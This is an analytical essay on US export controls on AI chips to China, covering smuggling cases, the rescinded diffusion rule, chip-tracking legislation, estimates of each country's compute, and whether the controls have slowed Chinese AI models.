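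Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Servers worth $2.5 billion allegedly went to a front company. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* describes the case as the smuggling of $2.5 billion in chips to China, but the indictment specifically says that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. The defendants allegedly also filled warehouses with fake products to deceive American officials.

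The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof against it, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He did admit that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some of its inspections.

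Neither case closely resembles the route Harithas imagined, in which chips pass through eight countries. The alleged Super Micro scheme began inside an established American supplier, which could probably have been certified easily. The servers reached the buyer named on the order, so a carrier would have had no missing shipment to report. Any diversion at Megaspeed also happened after delivery. Harithas was right to worry about false buyers, but his proposal would vet sellers and carriers much more thoroughly than the companies that end up with the chips.

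The smaller trade he described exists too. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its counts are almost certainly too low, but the 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Super Micro case. Better customs checks might stop shipments like these without affecting most of the known trade.

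CyberScoop puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for all of 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in that one case. In 2024 Harithas already thought BIS had too few staff to enforce the controls worldwide, so he wanted foreign customs services to share the work. But his scheme would still need BIS to help certify sellers, read the carriers' monthly reports and make spot checks. The Senate has backed a cheaper way of finding offenders. In May 2026 it passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

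### Caps on whole countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule extended advance approval to buyers and limited how much each country could buy. In his February 2025 paper for CSIS, Harithas explains its three tiers. Eighteen countries, mostly close allies, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, fell into Tier 2, where each country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027.

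Tier 2 countries could get chips beyond the cap. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards it. A Tier 2 data-centre company that passed security checks and cut its supply ties with China could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Approved American cloud companies could also build data centres in Tier 2 countries, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their compute in any one of them.

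Harithas warns that the national cap was tighter than it looked. The rule measured it in total processing performance, so a faster chip used up more of the allowance. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.27 H100s and its GB300 as about 3.79. He rounds the cap to 50,000 H100s, which he converts to 21,988 B200s or 13,193 GB300s. If chip performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the allowance would cover only about 6,400 of the newest chips by 2027.

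The calculation is right, but it makes the loss look bigger than it was. By the rule's own measure, 13,193 GB300s have the same processing performance as 50,000 H100s, which is more than six times that of the 25,000 A100s that Harithas says trained GPT-4. The country would lose ground only relative to Tier 1, where companies could keep buying better chips without a cap. That was deliberate, since the rule aimed to keep Tier 2 at least a generation behind the leading models.

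Harithas expected this deliberate lag to cause trouble, though he did not think Tier 2 governments would openly defy Washington. Huawei could not replace Nvidia for them in the short term. He expected them to buy what they could and gradually build a modest alternative, with simpler chips of their own and openly published AI models. The rule would push them towards open models because it restricted exports of the most powerful closed ones but exempted any that developers published. China was already the biggest contributor of open models. Malaysia had the most to lose, with plans to expand its data centres from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. Harithas granted that Washington might accept the resentment if it believed that artificial general intelligence was only two or three years away, but he thought the rule was too heavy-handed for long-term control of the technology.

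Harithas recommended a new "Tier 2A", with higher caps and quicker approval for countries that had large data-centre plans and agreed to enforce the controls better. He said Washington might also revise the thresholds every year. He also recommended that the United States compete with China in open-source AI, for example by letting vetted foreign researchers use computing power at American universities, and that BIS track chip installations automatically, with real-time data and early warnings of diversion.

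### The companion rule for chip factories

BIS issued a second rule, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, in the same month, after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through intermediaries. Foundries such as TSMC make chips to other companies' designs, and they had largely relied on customers to state whether a chip was fast enough to need a licence. A foundry now needs a licence to export chips of the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and finer unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for their performance. Companies with headquarters in China cannot become trusted designers.

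In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Harithas and Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at TSMC, say the two rules closed most of the known loopholes, but they doubt that BIS could administer them. BIS would depend on buyers to report how many chips they already had when they placed small orders, and it would need an accurate running total for every Tier 2 country to apply the national caps.

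They call export controls "speed bumps" that weaken Chinese AI in the short term and give the United States time to extend its lead. This is a stronger claim about short-term effects than Harithas makes elsewhere.

The later smuggling cases make the caps look more useful than his criticism suggests. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case and 111,000 in the Megaspeed case, each more than twice what a Tier 2 country could have imported under its cap. Buyers in one such country could hardly have ordered that many without government vetting. They might have spread their orders across several countries, though, and some of Megaspeed's imports came before the rule. Still, Harithas himself describes the reasoning behind the caps, which is that sending fewer chips abroad leaves fewer to divert when officials cannot watch every buyer.

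Harithas thought it "more likely than not" that the Trump administration would keep the rule and expand it, partly because it would be a strong bargaining tool. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The last reason is close to Harithas's own objection, but he misjudged how much it would matter to the administration. Because the caps never took effect, we cannot tell from later events whether they would have caused the slow drift he feared.

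The announcement did not cover the foundry rule. In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries, which restored some of the diffusion rule's reach.

### Tracking chips after delivery

In 2024 Harithas considered a registry that would record who owned each AI chip, but decided against it because nobody had worked out in detail how to run one and he worried about privacy. Intel had put a serial number in every Pentium III processor in 1999, and the backlash led it to drop the idea from later chips. Harithas therefore chose the less intrusive waybill. The comparison with Intel is weak. The Pentium III went into people's home computers, while an H100 normally sits in a company's data centre, where its location reveals little about any individual. A waybill also stops being useful on delivery, which is when the trouble began in both of the big cases.

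Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department's announcement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*) in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but it was not yet law.

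The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips and lets it choose the kind, such as a location signal from the chip or a periodic audit at the data centre. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text does not require surprise inspections, so owners could move evidence before the auditors came. The fake products in the Super Micro allegations suggest this is a serious weakness.

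The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's monitoring software, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

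Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). They cannot identify a building and could mislead near a border, such as the one between Vietnam and China. But Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres, is about a thousand miles from China, so even a rough location could show that a chip had been moved there, provided its new owner let it send the data.

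## China's computing power: his estimate and the record since

Smuggled chips are one part of China's supply. In the CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written around the start of 2025, Harithas estimates the rest and considers what China could do with it. He compares the two countries by computing power because the controls restrict chips in order to hold back China's AI. He thinks a country with far fewer chips in total can still keep up if it gives enough of them to one laboratory, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival without matching its arsenal.

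### The count

His figures come from SemiAnalysis and project how many AI chips each country would have at the end of 2025.

| Chips at the end of 2025 (projected) | Millions |
|---|---|
| US laboratories and large cloud companies | 13.26 |
| Other US data centres and specialist AI clouds | 1.05 |
| **US total** | **14.31** |
| A800s and H800s in China | 0.79 |
| H20s and B20s (another Nvidia chip for China) | 1.90 |
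| Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.90 |
| **China total** | **4.59** |

The paper's text rounds China's total to 4.6 million chips, but a later heading gives 4.8 million. Harithas seems to have used the larger number when he wrote that the United States would be 9.5 million chips ahead, since the component figures give a lead of 9.7 million. With either total, the United States would have about three times as many chips as China.

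His omissions matter more. He excludes smuggled chips because he could not quantify them, and he treats compute rented abroad as outside the paper's scope. If all 1.9 million H20s and B20s in the table were H20s, they would equal about 284,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). Epoch AI's later central estimate for smuggling was 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice that number.

Harithas also compares the two countries in exaflops, or quintillions of operations per second. China's National Unified Computing Power Network, a state project to pool the computing power of data centres, had a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. He puts the combined total of five American laboratories at 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. At 4 petaflops each, that comes to 8,840 exaflops, about thirty times the Chinese target.

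Harithas doesn't give a number format for either side. Four petaflops per H100 is Nvidia's peak figure for 8-bit numbers, and it assumes a technique that skips zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, an H100 peaks at about one petaflop. The American total would then be about 2,190 exaflops, and the ratio would be about seven if the Chinese target uses the same format. The target also doesn't cover all of China's compute, since the H20s in his table alone would supply about 280 exaflops at 16 bits. The thirtyfold figure is therefore not very useful. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026) reports a newer official target, which has the same uncertainty. The new target is close to the 2024 total Harithas gives for five American laboratories only if both figures use the same format.

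### Two time horizons

In the near term, Harithas expected China to combine modified Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and Huawei chips to build clusters as large as the biggest American ones. When he wrote, the largest was xAI's in Memphis, with about 100,000 chips. He thought China could probably match that already and could keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000, 500,000 or even a million chips.

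He expects this improvised supply to fail by 2030, when a single leading model may require millions of chips. On this view, the controls can let some chips through and still work, as long as China cannot gather enough of them to build a leading model.

The near-term claim depends on which chips one counts. The Memphis cluster used H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 against the H20's 2,368, so matching one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, roughly a third of the H20s and B20s in his table. Matching 300,000 H100s would take two million H20s, more than the table's total for both chips. Both figures ignore the extra time that a larger number of chips spends exchanging results.

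In theory, China could have built an equivalent of the Memphis cluster, but someone would have had to take a third of the H20s from the companies that bought them and give them to one laboratory. Harithas suggests that the Central Science and Technology Commission could do this. The Communist Party set it up in 2023 under Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who also leads the group that approves chip mergers and directs research money. The larger clusters would also have needed Huawei's chips, which run on different software from Nvidia's, making it hard to split one training run between them.

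Harithas lists several ways his long-run forecast could be wrong. China reportedly already trains models across several data centres, which would remove the need for one giant site. This is difficult because each site must adjust the model without waiting for the others, and an adjustment based on an outdated copy can make the model worse. Chinese researchers might also find algorithms that need much less compute. They might bypass silicon by using graphene or chips modelled on the brain, as Chinese carmakers came to lead in electric cars without mastering the petrol engine. And China might hide a large cluster in an aluminium smelter or near a big dam, where its electricity use would not stand out. He grants that China could just as well bet on the wrong technologies.

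### DeepSeek and the sale of better chips

The caveat about algorithms soon looked important. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, judges that the model roughly matched leading American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists such adaptation among the reasons chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to far more chips. Efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which helps whoever is behind, but they do not remove the advantage of having more compute.

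The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision to resume sales by saying China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. Its TPP is the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit of 4,800, so 100,000 H200s have as much processing power as about 670,000 H20s. AI Frontiers estimates that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Nvidia had designed the A800 and the H20 to fit under the threshold, but the government licensed the H200 even though it was far above the limit.

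Beijing is trying to do without American chips so that it can build up its own industry, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid them even where licences exist. Harithas assumed that China would get every chip it could. Some of China's chip shortage is now its government's choice, which makes it harder to tell how much of the shortage the American controls have caused.

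Many Chinese buyers still want the chips, though. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

### What Huawei can supply

Harithas's figure for Huawei was too high. He projected 1.9 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips for 2024 and 2025. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts sales at about 1.5 million by the end of March 2026, which is about a fifth lower even though the count ends three months later.

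He also counted these chips as domestic production, but many were not. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell cite reports that Huawei used shell companies to get two million pieces of Ascend silicon from TSMC. A 910C contains two of these pieces and a 910B contains one, so the 1.5 million chips would need about 2.4 million pieces, most of which could have come from TSMC.

Huawei now depends on Chinese factories. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect the company to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's six million. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which is less than the older 910C has, and about a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia this year, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei plans to make up for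 weaker chips by enlarging them, stacking them and wiring thousands together, but Nvidia is improving its own chips in some of the same ways.

This is the best evidence so far for Harithas's long-run argument, but it is a forecast, and it assumes that China will not make its own machines for the densest chips until after 2030.

### The gap in totals and in single sites

Harithas expected his three-to-one ratio in chips to understate the difference in compute, and it did. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but many are weak. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures rely mainly on customs records,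 so they may miss some smuggled chips.

Harithas, though, thinks the number that matters is how much computing power China can put in one place. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They used sales records to infer which chips Huawei would have installed. They estimated about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

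China has therefore built something close to the Memphis cluster of 2024, about two years later. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or more than a million H100-equivalents. China has reached the number of chips Harithas started from, but it has not kept up with the growth to 300,000 and beyond, as he thought it could. There is no sign that Beijing has reserved Horinger for one laboratory, and the campus probably serves many customers. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans its own site in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips. At half an H100 each, they would add another 80,000 H100-equivalents.

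His warning about secrecy applies here, since a satellite survey can miss a site. But a hidden site as powerful as Colossus 2 would need about 14 times as much Huawei hardware as Horinger, and enough power and cooling to run it. A country could also split a training run between sites, and Chinese laboratories have had another source of chips that satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show.

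### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Harithas did not count the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, mostly in nearby countries, and use over the internet. Because the chips never enter China, this was largely legal for years. The rented compute amounts to a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarises. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year average half an H100 each, its entire output is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than this year's rented compute.

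The US government moved to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule brings rented access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

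Sellers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

At least one leading Chinese laboratory was short of compute even before the rule. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its capacity.

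The rule's effect will be hard to isolate. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories also moved against smuggling and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) in the same month.

### The gap between models

So far Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

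*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the day a closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, while DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi scored 55 on a related index in October, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

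Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out anything American laboratories have built but not released.

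Even ten months is short compared with the gap in compute. New capacity worldwide grows about two and a half times a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a sevenfold gap represents about two years of growth. Chinese laboratories have made up the difference by copying published methods, distilling American models and renting chips. This counts against Harithas's choice of compute as the main yardstick, at least over a few years. It also fits his near-term forecast that Chinese laboratories could keep up despite a large overall disadvantage, though they did so without the giant clusters he had in mind.

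### Whether the controls work

Both sides of the wider dispute find support in this record. David Feith, a former US national security official, argues in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that China's best AI chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. He says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Gregory Allen thinks the controls on chipmaking machines held back SMIC's growth.

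Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They think the restrictions briefly set China back, then pushed it into an all-out effort to replace foreign technology. They want the United States to put more public money into its own chip research instead. They cite R1 and two laboratory devices from March 2025, a transistor made without silicon and a chip made of carbon nanotubes, as signs of what China might achieve. Harithas worries about the same kind of surprise. But neither device was in mass production, and Huawei's newest chip is still slower than one Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

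Harithas agrees with the critics that China can work around the controls for now, and with Feith that scale will eventually matter. He expects the controls' benefits to grow over time, while the critics expect them to fade.

A three-month gap between American and Chinese models cannot show whether the controls have slowed China, although people on both sides cite it as if it could. The answer depends on how far behind China would be if it had been able to buy any chip since 2022. If its laboratories would have caught up or pulled ahead, the controls have set them back at least three months. If they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing at the frontier so far.

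Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without export controls, but there are some clues. Moonshot turned away subscribers for lack of compute, and buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips, so Chinese companies could have used more chips than they had. But all countries outside the United States and China together received only about 18 per cent of the world's new AI compute, even though most of them could buy chips freely for much of that time. This suggests that the American lead is due in large part to American spending, and that without the controls China would probably still have trailed in compute, though by less.

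Rhodium Group has modelled how much US policy could still affect the gap in compute. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies, the United States would have five times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 with slow growth in China's chip production, and three times as much with fast growth. If Washington instead enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio would be 17 with slow growth and five with fast growth, the same as with cloud access and slow growth.
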